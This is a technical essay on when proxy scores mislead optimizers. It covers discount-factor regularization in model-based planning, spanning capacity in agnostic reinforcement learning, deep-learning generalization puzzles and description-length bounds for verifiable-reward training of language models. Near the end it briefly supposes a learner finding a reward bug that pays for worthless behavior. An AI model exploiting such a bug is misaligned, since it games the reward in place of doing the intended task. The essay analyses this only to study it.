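Jiang and colleagues then tried a problem in which the simulator is accurate but the planner can use only a limited number of runs. In RockSample, a standard test problem, a rover with an unreliable sensor looks for valuable rocks on a map. Before each move, the planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs from the current position and built a search tree from them. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. The trajectory trees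 of Kearns and colleagues include every sequence of actions, but these trees include only a sample of sequences, so their deeper branches are based on fewer runs.

In practice, a planner has to choose the horizon without knowing the real environment. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned on two with each candidate discount, and scored the resulting policy on a model built from the third. The chosen discounts came close to the best fixed discount at every sample size. They warn that the method is biased because a policy's value is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities, so the estimated value can be wrong on average even if the estimated probabilities are right on average.

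### Is the horizon really a measure of capacity?

In the table, the bound seems to depend much more on the discount than on the number of policies. Moving from a discount of 0 to 0.99 multiplies the model-error part by 10,000, even with no increase in the number of policies. Counting all 1,024 policies instead of one raises that part by only 43 percent, because the count appears inside a logarithm and a square root. If the class really had only one policy, the planner couldn't choose the wrong one, so the loss from model error would be zero and the 81.8 in the table would be entirely slack.

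*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an error bound that depends on the horizon but not on the number of policies. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\epsilon$ at every step. Over $H$ steps, the estimated value of any policy can then be off by up to $\epsilon H(H-1)/2$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the bound is 0.045 over 10 steps and 4.95 over 100. It grows with the square of the horizon, as Jiang and colleagues' bound does, and it applies even to a single policy that was not selected from a set of candidates.

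When only the final state counts, errors can grow more slowly. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that try to reach a goal using a neural network that predicts future states in an abstract form. Its upper bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. The bound also includes the Rademacher complexity of the set of models the network could have learned, but not of the set of plans.

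The size of $\Pi_\gamma$ is difficult to measure. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) estimated it for random worlds in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They fixed the rewards, drew transition probabilities repeatedly, and stopped after 5,000 consecutive draws produced no new optimal policy. The count grew gradually with the discount factor, to about 20 policies at 0.99. That is far below the 256 in the theorem, which allows any transition probabilities, including the heaven-and-hell worlds that these random draws can't produce.

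Using this estimate, Arumugam and colleagues report that the bound favors an intermediate horizon only between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples. The upper figure is about right, but the lower one doesn't follow from the formula, which begins to favor an intermediate horizon at roughly 100 samples of each action in each state. They also say that the pattern hardly depends on how the number of policies grows, as one would expect if the bound depends mostly on the squared horizon.

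Their experiments give better evidence that capacity matters. They use "planner overfitting" to mean that a planner exploits errors in its model. In one experiment, they trained a model of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently, on 40,000 recorded episodes. They then trained policies inside the model, using neural networks with between 1 and 2,000 units in their hidden layer. Scores in the model kept rising with network size, but scores in the actual game fell beyond about 250 units. The horizon was the same throughout, so errors accumulating over more steps can't explain the decline. However, larger networks may also be easier to train, in which case the search became stronger as the class grew.

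In another experiment they made the planner assume that some fraction of its future actions would be random. This planner can't rely on a long, exact sequence of moves that works only in the model. Results were best at an intermediate fraction, and that fraction fell as the model improved. This was almost a mirror image of the results for the discount factor. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that random actions may work by shortening the effective horizon, since they make distant states harder to predict.

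The amount of data matters because it affects the model's accuracy. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that faces a series of related tasks and can use what it learned in earlier ones. They mixed some correct prior knowledge into the estimated model of a random world the same size as Jiang and colleagues'. The regret fell and the best planning horizon got longer, even though the number of samples stayed the same.

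### When the expert's reward is unknown

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) extends the argument to inferring a reward function from an expert's recorded actions. The proxy is a policy's value under the inferred reward. The paper's limit on regret has the same two parts, with the number of recorded actions in place of $n$. Its experiments on four tasks support using a horizon shorter than the expert's when there are few recorded actions.

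They also attribute this to a class of policies that grows with the horizon, but the class doesn't grow under their definition. The definition fixes the transition probabilities and includes every policy that is optimal for some reward function with a unique best immediate action in each state. Any policy is optimal at every horizon if the actions it chooses earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The class therefore contains all $|A|^{|S|}$ policies even at the shortest horizon, and the horizon affects their bound only through the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and the loss from looking less far ahead. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the rewards fixed, and noted that otherwise every policy could be optimal at every discount factor.

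### A shorter horizon as a less detailed model

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, offer a different account of why short horizons help. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.99 and the planner uses 0.9. They prove that it will choose the same policy as a planner that uses 0.99 but whose model includes a 1/11 chance, at each step, of jumping to a state drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of the current state and action. The possible jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, which doesn't change their ranking, but it also reduces the weight of what the model predicts for each particular action.

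In this example, the planner treats the data as if they included one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. An action with 1,000 real observations gets 100 imaginary ones, while an action with 10 gets one. A sensible correction would instead rely on the data more where there are more of them. Rathnam and colleagues found that shortening the horizon works poorly when data are unevenly spread, and that adjusting the model separately for each state and action works better. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that the benefit of a lower discount depends strongly on the size and distribution of the data.

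This account is compatible with the first theorem, since a planner that discounts its model's predictions can also justify fewer policies. But the size of the class is a single number for the whole problem, so it doesn't reflect where the model's errors are concentrated. The best planning horizon can differ between two datasets of the same size if one has few observations of the actions that matter most.

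Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the earlier bounds loose because they ignore the structure of the world. For example, if actions don't affect which state comes next, a planner loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. Yet the first part of Jiang and colleagues' bound is still 99 in the worked example.

Lefebvre and Durand's bound on the loss from a short horizon includes two measures of structure: how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, and the difference in value between the best and worst states. If either is zero, the bound is zero. At every discount factor, at least 80 percent of the random worlds they tested met a condition that makes their bound tighter than the earlier one. But calculating the bound requires knowing the true world, so a planner can't use it directly to choose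 a horizon.

### Searching harder at the same horizon

In robotics, planners now often use world models, which are neural networks that predict what a robot's camera will see after a sequence of actions. Planning suffers when these predictions don't extend far enough ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested robot-arm tasks whose goals were 16 to 53 steps away. With predictions of only five steps, the model could rank actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps ahead. For distant goals, planning with feedback after each move succeeded in 30 percent of episodes, and extending the predictions to the goal raised this to 47 percent.

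Failure over long distances can also come from a score that is a poor proxy for progress, rather than from the model or the horizon. In one set of experiments in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner using such a score saw its success rate fall from 94 percent to 26 percent when the goal was four times as far away. With the same model but a score that estimated how long it would take to reach the goal, the planner succeeded 98 percent of the time at both distances. On another model, the new score did worse than a simpler one because the model's predictions drifted too far from anything the score had been trained on.

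A planner can also search harder without looking further ahead. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, kept the model and the horizon fixed while a gradient search improved plans for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. They measured the predicted and actual error, meaning how far the robot ended up from its immediate target. The actual error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 search steps and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The class of plans stayed the same, so neither its capacity nor the horizon can explain the growing gap.

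They also compared gradient search with simple selection. A second network, trained on recorded movements, proposed 100 plans for reaching the target, and the world model picked the one it predicted would do best. The chosen plan's real error was 20.2, lower than at any stage of the gradient search they measured. This fits Garrabrant's hunch that an imperfect check stays useful for sampled options longer than for options found by local search. Unlike random samples, though, these plans came from a network that had learned what successful movements look like, which kept them close to situations the world model could predict.

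Liu and colleagues also gave the model eight plans at a time and measured how often it picked the one that actually worked best. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. It picked correctly 22 percent of the time among the generator's plans and 12 percent among plans from gradient search. Choosing among the gradient-search plans was harder anyway, because each was already the best result of its own search and had a low predicted error.

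## Learning a policy by acting in an unknown environment

A robot that has to navigate an unfamiliar warehouse may have neither a simulator nor records from an earlier trial. It then observes only the results of its own actions. If it turns left, it has to go back to the start and try again to find out what was on the right.

Learning from rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. Many of its guarantees require the learner to start with a class of models or value functions that contains the correct one. Agnostic reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The learner is given a class of policies $\Pi$ and knows nothing about how the environment works. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class, even if that best policy is poor.

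In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a property of the policy class that determines how much data is needed to learn a policy. In their setting, a run lasts $H$ steps, the total reward is at most 1, and each state can occur at only one step.

The learner has three obvious methods. It can try every policy separately, which takes a number of runs proportional to the number of policies. It can learn what each action does in each state, which takes a number proportional to the number of state-action pairs. Or it can score every policy on the same runs of random actions, which takes a number proportional to $2^H$ when there are two actions. For some policy classes, no method does much better than the best of these three.

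A learner can do far better with other classes. Suppose each policy takes action 0 in every state except one, where it takes action 1. With 20 steps and a million possible states at each step, there are 20 million policies, 40 million state-action pairs and about a million sequences of actions. But Jia and colleagues show that on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough, up to logarithmic factors, however many states there are.

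### Counting what a class can reach

These policies are easy to search because they hardly ever behave differently from one another. To measure this, Jia and colleagues define the spanning capacity. Take a deterministic world, in which each action in each state always has the same result. Pick a step and count the state-action pairs that at least one policy in the class reaches at that step. The spanning capacity is the largest such count over all steps $h$ and all deterministic worlds $M$:

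$$\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)=\max_{h}\,\max_{M}\;\bigl|\{(s,a):\text{ some policy in }\Pi\text{ reaches }(s,a)\text{ at step }h\text{ in }M\}\bigr|.$$

They interpret it as the largest "needle in a haystack" that the class can hide. In the world with the largest count, a reward of 1 can be placed on one of those pairs and no reward anywhere else. Each run visits only one pair at that step, so a learner with no hints has to try them one by one.

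If the class contains every policy on a small state space, the spanning capacity can't exceed the number of state-action pairs at a step. With 10 states per step and two actions, this limit is 20, even though there are $2^{200}$ policies over 20 steps. Now suppose the class contains only policies that take action 0 in every state except one. Each policy follows the run in which every action is 0 unless it reaches its exceptional state, and after leaving the run there it takes action 0 again. There are at most $H$ places to leave, so the spanning capacity is $H+1$, counting the run that never leaves.

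VC dimension ranks classes very differently. For 20 steps and two actions:

| Policies in the class | VC dimension | Spanning capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All policies on 10 states per step | 200 | 20 |
| One exceptional state | 1 | 21 |
| Up to three exceptional states | 3 | 1,351 |
| A cutoff on one number | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Linear in two variables | 3 | 1,048,576 |

A cutoff policy applies the same threshold rule at every step. In an environment that works like a number-guessing game, the first state shows the number 8. Policies with a cutoff above 8 move to a state that shows 12, and the others move to one that shows 4. Each later state halves the remaining range in the same way. After four steps, 16 policies with cutoffs spread between 0 and 16 are all in different states, and after 20 steps more than a million policies can be in different states. Linear policies in two variables include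 cutoff policies, so their spanning capacity is also $2^H$, the maximum for any class with two actions.

VC dimension doesn't capture this because it is measured on a fixed set of points. On the numbers 4, 8 and 12, cutoff policies can produce only four of the eight possible patterns of answers. In the game, though, no policy encounters both 4 and 12, so those four patterns are enough to produce every sequence of two actions.

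A small change in the class can also affect the VC dimension and the spanning capacity very differently. If a policy may choose a separate exceptional state at each of the 20 steps, instead of one for the whole run, the VC dimension rises from 1 to 20 and the spanning capacity from 21 to more than a million.

Some other measures from learning theory come closer to capturing reach. They all start from a base policy in the class and ask how other policies can depart from it:

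- The star number is the largest number of states for which the class has policies that each differ from the base in exactly one of them.
- The threshold dimension is the length of the longest list of states such that, for every place in the list, some policy agrees with the base before that place and differs from it from there on.
- The eluder dimension, which appears in many guarantees for reinforcement learning, is the length of the longest list in which, for every state, some policy differs from the base there but agrees with it on all the earlier states.

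VC dimension is never larger than any of these, but it can be far smaller. Li's thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), proves that the eluder dimension is finite if and only if the star number and the threshold dimension are both finite. It also shows that, for policies that treat a state the same way at every step, a threshold dimension of $T$ guarantees a spanning capacity of at least $T$ rounded down to a power of two, up to the maximum of $2^H$. For linear policies in two variables, $T$ is infinite.

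The spanning capacity is at most 2 to the power of the eluder dimension. Li notes that Steve Hanneke has since proved that this bound is never below the number of policies. The spanning capacity can't exceed the number of policies anyway, so the bound adds nothing. The eluder dimension can also greatly overestimate reach. For example, with a million states, it is about a million for the policies with one exceptional state.

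### How many trees, and how large

In Kearns and colleagues' trajectory trees, VC dimension limits the number of trees the learner needs. Spanning capacity limits the size of each tree, because the learner can leave out any branch that no policy in the class would take. Over 20 steps, a tree for cutoff policies can need all 2.1 million branches, while a tree for policies with one exceptional state needs at most 230, even though both classes have VC dimension 1.

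With a simulator that can start from any state the learner has seen, Jia and colleagues show that the number of calls to it need be no more than of order

$$\frac{H\,\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

They also prove that for every class, some world requires at least on the order of $\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)/\varepsilon^2$ calls. For infinite classes with two actions, the VC dimension replaces $\log|\Pi|$, up to logarithmic factors. The data requirement must also grow with the VC dimension, but it isn't known whether it must grow with the product of $\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)$ and the VC dimension, as the upper bound does.

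So a class can be hard to search in two ways. The learner may need a lot of data before it can trust the scores, or it may have to explore much of the environment before it has any scores.

Spanning capacity describes the worst possible world, and most worlds should be easier. Coverability is a measure for one particular world. For each step, we add up the highest probability with which any policy in the class reaches each state-action pair, and coverability is the largest of these sums. Jia and colleagues prove that the largest coverability over all worlds, including random ones, equals the spanning capacity.

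Li compares spanning capacity to VC dimension and coverability to Rademacher complexity, which takes account of the actual data. A learner that has only a class of policies can't, in general, use low coverability to reduce the data it needs. Li constructs a case in which coverability stays constant while the data requirement for such a learner grows exponentially with the horizon, even with a simulator. Low coverability can help learners that begin with a class containing the correct value function.

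### Without a simulator

When transitions are deterministic, a learner can return to any state by repeating the same actions, so the same bounds hold without a simulator. When transitions are random, a learner without a simulator can need far more runs. Jia and colleagues prove that for every whole number $\ell \ge 2$, and every small enough $\varepsilon$ within a range that depends on $H$, some class has spanning capacity at most of order $H^{4\ell+2}$ but requires every learner to use on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$ runs (or $2^{H/3}$, if that is smaller). With a simulator, the number of runs needed scales as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for every class, apart from logarithmic factors.

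The proof uses combination locks. Each run starts at one of $2^{2H}$ locks, picked at random. At a small fraction of the locks, a policy that makes every move correctly has a 3/4 chance of a reward, and one that makes any mistake has a 1/2 chance. At all the other locks, the chance is 1/2 whatever the policy does. The learner can't tell from the states whether its moves so far have been correct. With a simulator, it can return to the same lock as often as it likes. Without one, if each run has $H = 20$ steps, it would need about a million runs before any lock was likely to come up twice.

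Online learning is possible if the class also has what Jia and colleagues call a sunflower structure. This requires a small core of $K$ policies and, for each policy in the class, a list of at most $D$ special states. Between visits to its special states, a policy must behave like some member of the core. For the policies with one exceptional state, the core consists of the policy that always takes action 0 and, for each step, the policy that takes action 1 at that step only, so $K = H+1$ and $D = 1$.

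The learner can then run core policies picked at random and use each run to score every policy that would have acted the same way, as in the job-training trial. With 20 steps and 21 core policies, any run that a one-exception policy could produce is at least 1/21 as likely when the learner picks core policies at random as when it follows that policy. If the learner instead picked each action at random, the run would be about a millionth as likely.

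Other classes can have policies that visit several special states in one run. Jia and colleagues' algorithm, POPLER, finds the special states that some policy reaches often and collects extra runs from them. It ignores the rest, which have little effect on any policy's value. The number of runs it needs is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$K^2\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H D^6\,\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^4}\right)\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

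For the one-exception policies with 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the general formula gives about 1.9 billion before the logarithm. The $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ rate for the same class gives 800,000, so the general formula is a poor estimate of how much data a learner needs. Neither a small spanning capacity nor the sunflower structure is enough alone. Nobody knows whether the sunflower structure is necessary, and Li's thesis lists the data requirement of online learning as an open problem.

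Expert advice can remove the need to explore. If the learner can ask an expert how much each action is worth, and the expert's policy belongs to the class, the amount of data the learner needs no longer depends on the spanning capacity. That amount can again grow in proportion to the spanning capacity if the expert's policy lies outside the class, even when some policy in the class earns just as much as the expert's.

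### From training to deployment

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compare an agent's performance in training with its performance after deployment. At each step they take the value of the best action minus the value of the action the agent chose, assuming optimal behavior from then on, and add up these losses over a run. They then bound the difference between the expected loss in deployment and the average loss over $T$ training runs. When the two environments are the same, the difference is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

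$$2L_\Pi H\sqrt{2\ln|A|}\;+\;4\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat{\mathfrak R}_h\;+\;6H^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4H/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions. The term $\hat{\mathfrak R}_h$ is the Rademacher complexity, computed on the training states, of the values of the actions that different policies would choose at step $h$. The constant $L_\Pi$ bounds how much changing the policy can alter the average of these values by leading the agent to different states.

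The term with $L_\Pi$ accounts for policy drift. The agent collected its training data under a series of earlier policies, which may have visited different states from the final policy. This term does not depend on the number of runs.

It also doesn't measure how far the policy actually moved. The proof limits each update to a tiny KL divergence and adds up the changes to get $\sqrt{2\ln|A|}$, which bounds the total variation distance between two policies. That distance can never exceed 1, but $\sqrt{2\ln|A|}$ is at least 1.18 for any agent with a choice of actions, so one could replace it with 1 and drop the limit on updates. The theorem also assumes that training runs are independent, although in practice each policy depends on what happened in earlier runs.

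Qian and colleagues tested some consequences of the theory on two small grid games, Taxi and Cliff Walking. During training, but not in deployment, a random action replaced the agent's choice up to 10 percent of the time. They expected a penalty on large network weights to reduce the Rademacher complexity and therefore shrink the gap. With a penalty of $10^{-3}$, the average gap fell from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking. But a penalty 10,000 times weaker did nearly as well, with gaps of 16.2 and 162.7, and some penalties in between did worse. Each figure is an average over only five training runs. The penalties probably helped, but this is weak evidence that they did so by reducing capacity.

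### Is reach a kind of optimization power?

Spanning capacity is easy to calculate for simple classes but is of little use for neural networks. With two actions, any class that can apply fine enough cutoffs to a single input already has the maximum spanning capacity, $2^H$, so a tiny network and an enormous one can get the same value. The Rademacher complexity in Qian and colleagues' bound depends on the optimal value function, which the agent usually doesn't know.

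Spanning capacity also doesn't track the proxy gap. Suppose a reward of 1 is hidden in one of a million places and the learner has time for 1,000 runs. It will almost certainly find nothing and end up with a policy that scored 0 and is worth 0, so the gap is zero and the regret is 1. This is the reverse of the optimizer's curse among equally good options, where the gap is positive and the regret is zero. A class with greater spanning capacity has more places where a reward could be, but a learner won't necessarily overrate what it finds there.

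Class capacity is also the same for every search method. The combination locks show that the kind of access to the environment can matter more than the class, since searching the same policies can be feasible with a simulator and practically impossible without one. Bartlett and Tewari's policies, which memorize their starting states, fail differently because the learner reaches everything it needs to but gets misleading scores.

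All these theorems take the reward as given. If the reward is misspecified, the needle might be a bug that gives high reward for worthless behavior. A large spanning capacity then means that a learner with no hints could take a very long time to find the bug. This offers little protection in practice, because a real reward may rise gradually on the way to the bug and guide the learner to it.

Qian and colleagues consider a reward that differs between training and deployment by up to $\varphi$ at each step, which increases their bound on the gap by $H(H+1)\varphi$. With $H = 20$ steps and $\varphi = 0.1$, this adds 42 to the bound, while the total loss over a run can be at most 210. Neither more training runs nor a smaller class of policies reduces this term.

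## Training a language model on answers that can be checked

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, answered Garrabrant's question for overfitting in a neural network trained on a fixed dataset. VC theory is the natural tool here, but Kosoy pointed out that it is known to fail for deep learning, because the VC dimension of a typical network is far too large to explain how little data it needs. It is also unclear why gradient descent does well enough in practice, since finding the best-scoring network is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

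Kosoy was most hopeful about a theorem on networks with up to three layers. It shows that a fairly realistic form of gradient descent can learn any function that a somewhat smaller and smoother network could compute. On this view, the large network is only a means of learning a simpler function, so the relevant capacity is that of the simpler class of functions.

### Networks that fit random labels

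An earlier experiment shows a limit of this idea. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again. Inception, a network with about 1.6 million weights, matched every training label both times. It classified 86 percent of new images correctly after training on the real labels, but only 10 percent, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones.

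The gap was therefore 14 points in one case and 90 in the other, with the same network and training method. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not depend on the labels, so each has the same value in both cases, and any bound based on them that allows for a gap of 90 points cannot explain the gap of 14. The experiment also comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly, since that is how well a class can fit random signs, and the result was nearly the maximum.

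Standard methods for preventing overfitting made little difference. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, Inception fitted 95 percent of about a million random labels without those methods and about 90 percent with them.

Gradient descent explores more than a simple part of the class, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains. Training on random labels left almost no errors on the training images, and it would have left many if training explored only a simple part. Kosoy's simpler class may describe what networks learn from data with a pattern, but it can't include everything that training can find.

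### Only the networks that training finds

A stricter version of the reply would count only the networks that training produces from real data. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that even this can fail. Its simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a short part that reveals the correct label and a very long part that is pure noise. Training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, so the classifier learns the signal but also stores the noise from every training input.

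The signal contributes 4 points toward the right answer in every case. On a training case, the stored noise matches the case's own noise and adds about 32 more. On a new case, the stored noise is unrelated and adds almost nothing, so the classifier is still nearly always right. But if someone reverses the sign of the noise in every training case, the stored noise subtracts about 32 and the classifier gets all of those cases wrong.

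The reversed dataset is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. So for any sample the researcher has, training could have produced a classifier from the reversed version, and that classifier gets the whole sample wrong although it is almost perfect on new cases. The largest difference between a sample score and a true value is therefore close to 1, even if every classifier in the class is excellent. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an actual two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units.

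In this example, though, the sample underrates the classifier, while Goodhart's law is about options that the proxy overrates. No classifier in the class can be overrated by much, because all their true accuracies are near 1. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their argument wouldn't apply to a bound on overrating alone, but that existing techniques bound errors in both directions. Rademacher complexity, for example, has to be large enough to cover the larger of the two errors.

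They also tested some bounds that use the size of a network's weights instead of their number. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the error on new images fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, where $m$ is the number of training images. The bounds rose roughly as $m^{0.68}$, so they were too loose and also moved in the wrong direction.

### Description length as capacity

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that an older kind of bound already handles these results. Before looking at the data, one gives every option a weight, called its prior probability, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The limit on an option's gap then depends on its weight, not on the size of the class. The class can include every possible network, as long as training tends to return networks with high weights.

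A common choice is to halve an option's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. For a network, the description can be any file from which a fixed program can rebuild it, so the length of a compressed file is usable even if a shorter file exists.

This measure does distinguish real labels from random ones. A rule that fits $n$ random yes/no labels perfectly generally needs a description of about $n$ bits, because a shorter description couldn't record the results of $n$ coin tosses. The bound then allows a gap of about $\sqrt{(\ln 2)/2}$, or 0.59, and the actual gap is 0.5. If the labels follow a pattern that takes only $n/100$ bits to describe, the bound for a rule that uses the pattern is about 0.06.

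Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. A non-vacuous bound is tight enough to rule something out. Nagarajan and Kolter note, however, that such results often apply to a compressed version of a network, and compression may remove the stored noise that causes the trouble.

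### A bound for verifiable rewards

After pretraining, developers often train language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program checks them, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running tests on code. Training then makes the answers that pass more likely. The proxy is the average reward on the training prompts. The true value, for now, is the average reward on new prompts from the same source, scored by the same checker.

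This kind of training may need to change the model very little. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that each checked answer supplies about one bit of information, namely whether it passed. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each would then supply at most 320,000 bits, however large the model is.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made much smaller changes. They froze a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Fixed random matrices converted these numbers into adjustments throughout the network. The model's accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 76 to 91 percent. Training the same number of parameters to imitate written solutions raised accuracy to only 83 percent.

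*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) uses small changes like these to prove guarantees. The options are changes to a fixed base model. A change $h$ that compresses to $C$ bits has a prior weight $P(h)$ of at least about $2^{-C}/C^2$, where the factor of $C^2$ accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the description ends.

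With rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a single fixed change's average over $m$ prompts is too high by $t$ or more to $e^{-2mt^2}$. The finite-class bound allowed every option the same chance of a misleading score, but Zhu and colleagues allow the change $h$ a chance of $\delta P(h)$. Since the prior weights add up to at most 1, the chance that any change at all exceeds its own margin is at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2mt^2}$ equal to $\delta P(h)$ gives

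$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

If $2^k$ changes have equal weight, $\ln(1/P(h))$ equals $k\ln 2$, which gives the finite-class margin. With unequal weights, the margin is larger for changes that are harder to describe.

A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so its score on a prompt varies from one answer to the next. Zhu and colleagues draw the random numbers separately from the model, much as Ng and Jordan did for random events in a simulator. At each step, they add a random number to the model's score for every possible next token and take the token with the highest total. With the right distribution of random numbers, each token has the same probability as in ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the change to the model.

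There are now two sources of error: the training prompts are only a sample of all prompts, and the $n$ answers to each prompt are only a sample of what the model might write. Zhu and colleagues bound each error separately, allowing each a total chance of $\delta/2$, and add the results. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every change satisfies

$$U(h)-V(h)\;\le\;\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

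The 1 in the first bracket comes from the prompts and the $1/\sqrt n$ from the answers. Averaging the $n$ rewards for each prompt first, then applying Hoeffding's inequality once to the $m$ averages, would cover both errors and remove the $1/\sqrt n$.

Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, the confidence level is 95 percent and the change compresses to 1,000 bits. The three terms in the numerator are 693, 14 and 4. Dividing their sum by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.19, which is the limit on the gap if there are many answers per prompt. With 64 answers per prompt, the limit is 0.21. Counting every bit of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter would instead make $C$ 112 billion and the limit about 1,970. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 and a limit of 1,970 doesn't constrain it.

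### Making the change small enough

To keep the margin near 0.1, the description can use only about one bit for every 35 prompts. The estimate of 320,000 bits for 10,000 problems would give a margin of 3.3. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a companion post to the paper, says that with 500,000 prompts the change must fit in a few kilobytes. LoRA, the usual method for training small changes, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For a model with 4 billion parameters, even the smallest version of LoRA is over 500 times too big.

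Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" with a much larger LoRA change and no limit on its description length. They then trained a "student" that started from the same base model but had only 3,984 adjustable numbers. The student generated its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token, which is far more information than a single pass or fail. Finally, they rounded each adjustable number to one of five values and compressed the result. They had tried ten numbers of values and kept the best, so they added 4 bits to the description to account for that choice.

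The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The checkers compared math and general-knowledge answers with known correct answers, ran tests on programs, and ran database queries to see whether they returned the right results. The last column below is the margin from the formula at 95 percent confidence. About 2 points of that margin arise because Zhu and colleagues measured each student's accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts instead of all of them.

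| Task | Prompts | Compressed change (bits) | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

All four changes fit in less than a kilobyte. Even with the margin subtracted, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. The students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy. The guarantee applies only to the students, because the teachers' changes are far too large. Training the small change directly on rewards, without a teacher, gave a guaranteed accuracy about 15 percent lower on average.

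The margins depend heavily on which prompts one counts. The teacher and the student each trained for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so a single run used at most 12,800 prompts. Even counting repeated runs to choose a learning rate, most of the prompts in the table were not used in training. The guarantee is still valid, but it mostly covers prompts that were as unfamiliar to the student as future prompts would be. With only the 25,600 prompts that one teacher and one student could have used, the margin for math would have been about 39 points.

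A much simpler guarantee applies to prompts that nobody used to choose the model. Its formula doesn't include description length, because there is only one model to test. With 4,096 fresh prompts and 64 answers to each, the margin is about 2.4 points. Zhu and colleagues used this version to test each student on the other three tasks. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's measured accuracy. The best result was the math student's guarantee on general knowledge, which was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The database student's guarantee on math was 4 points below it. A developer who can set prompts aside will usually get a tighter guarantee this way. The bound based on description length is more useful for explaining when a score on the training data can be trusted.

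### Counting the change instead of the network

The bound depends only on the number of bits needed to get from the base model to the trained one, because the base model existed before anyone drew the training prompts. It does not depend on the number of parameters, which is 4 billion before and after training, or on the enormous range of behavior the model could represent.

This requires the base model to be independent of those prompts. If its pretraining data included some of the same problems, it may already have memorized their answers, and a change with a very short description might make it produce them. The score on the training prompts could then be much too high despite the short description. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Meta's Llama models to reach the same accuracy, and suggested that Qwen may have seen similar examples in pretraining.

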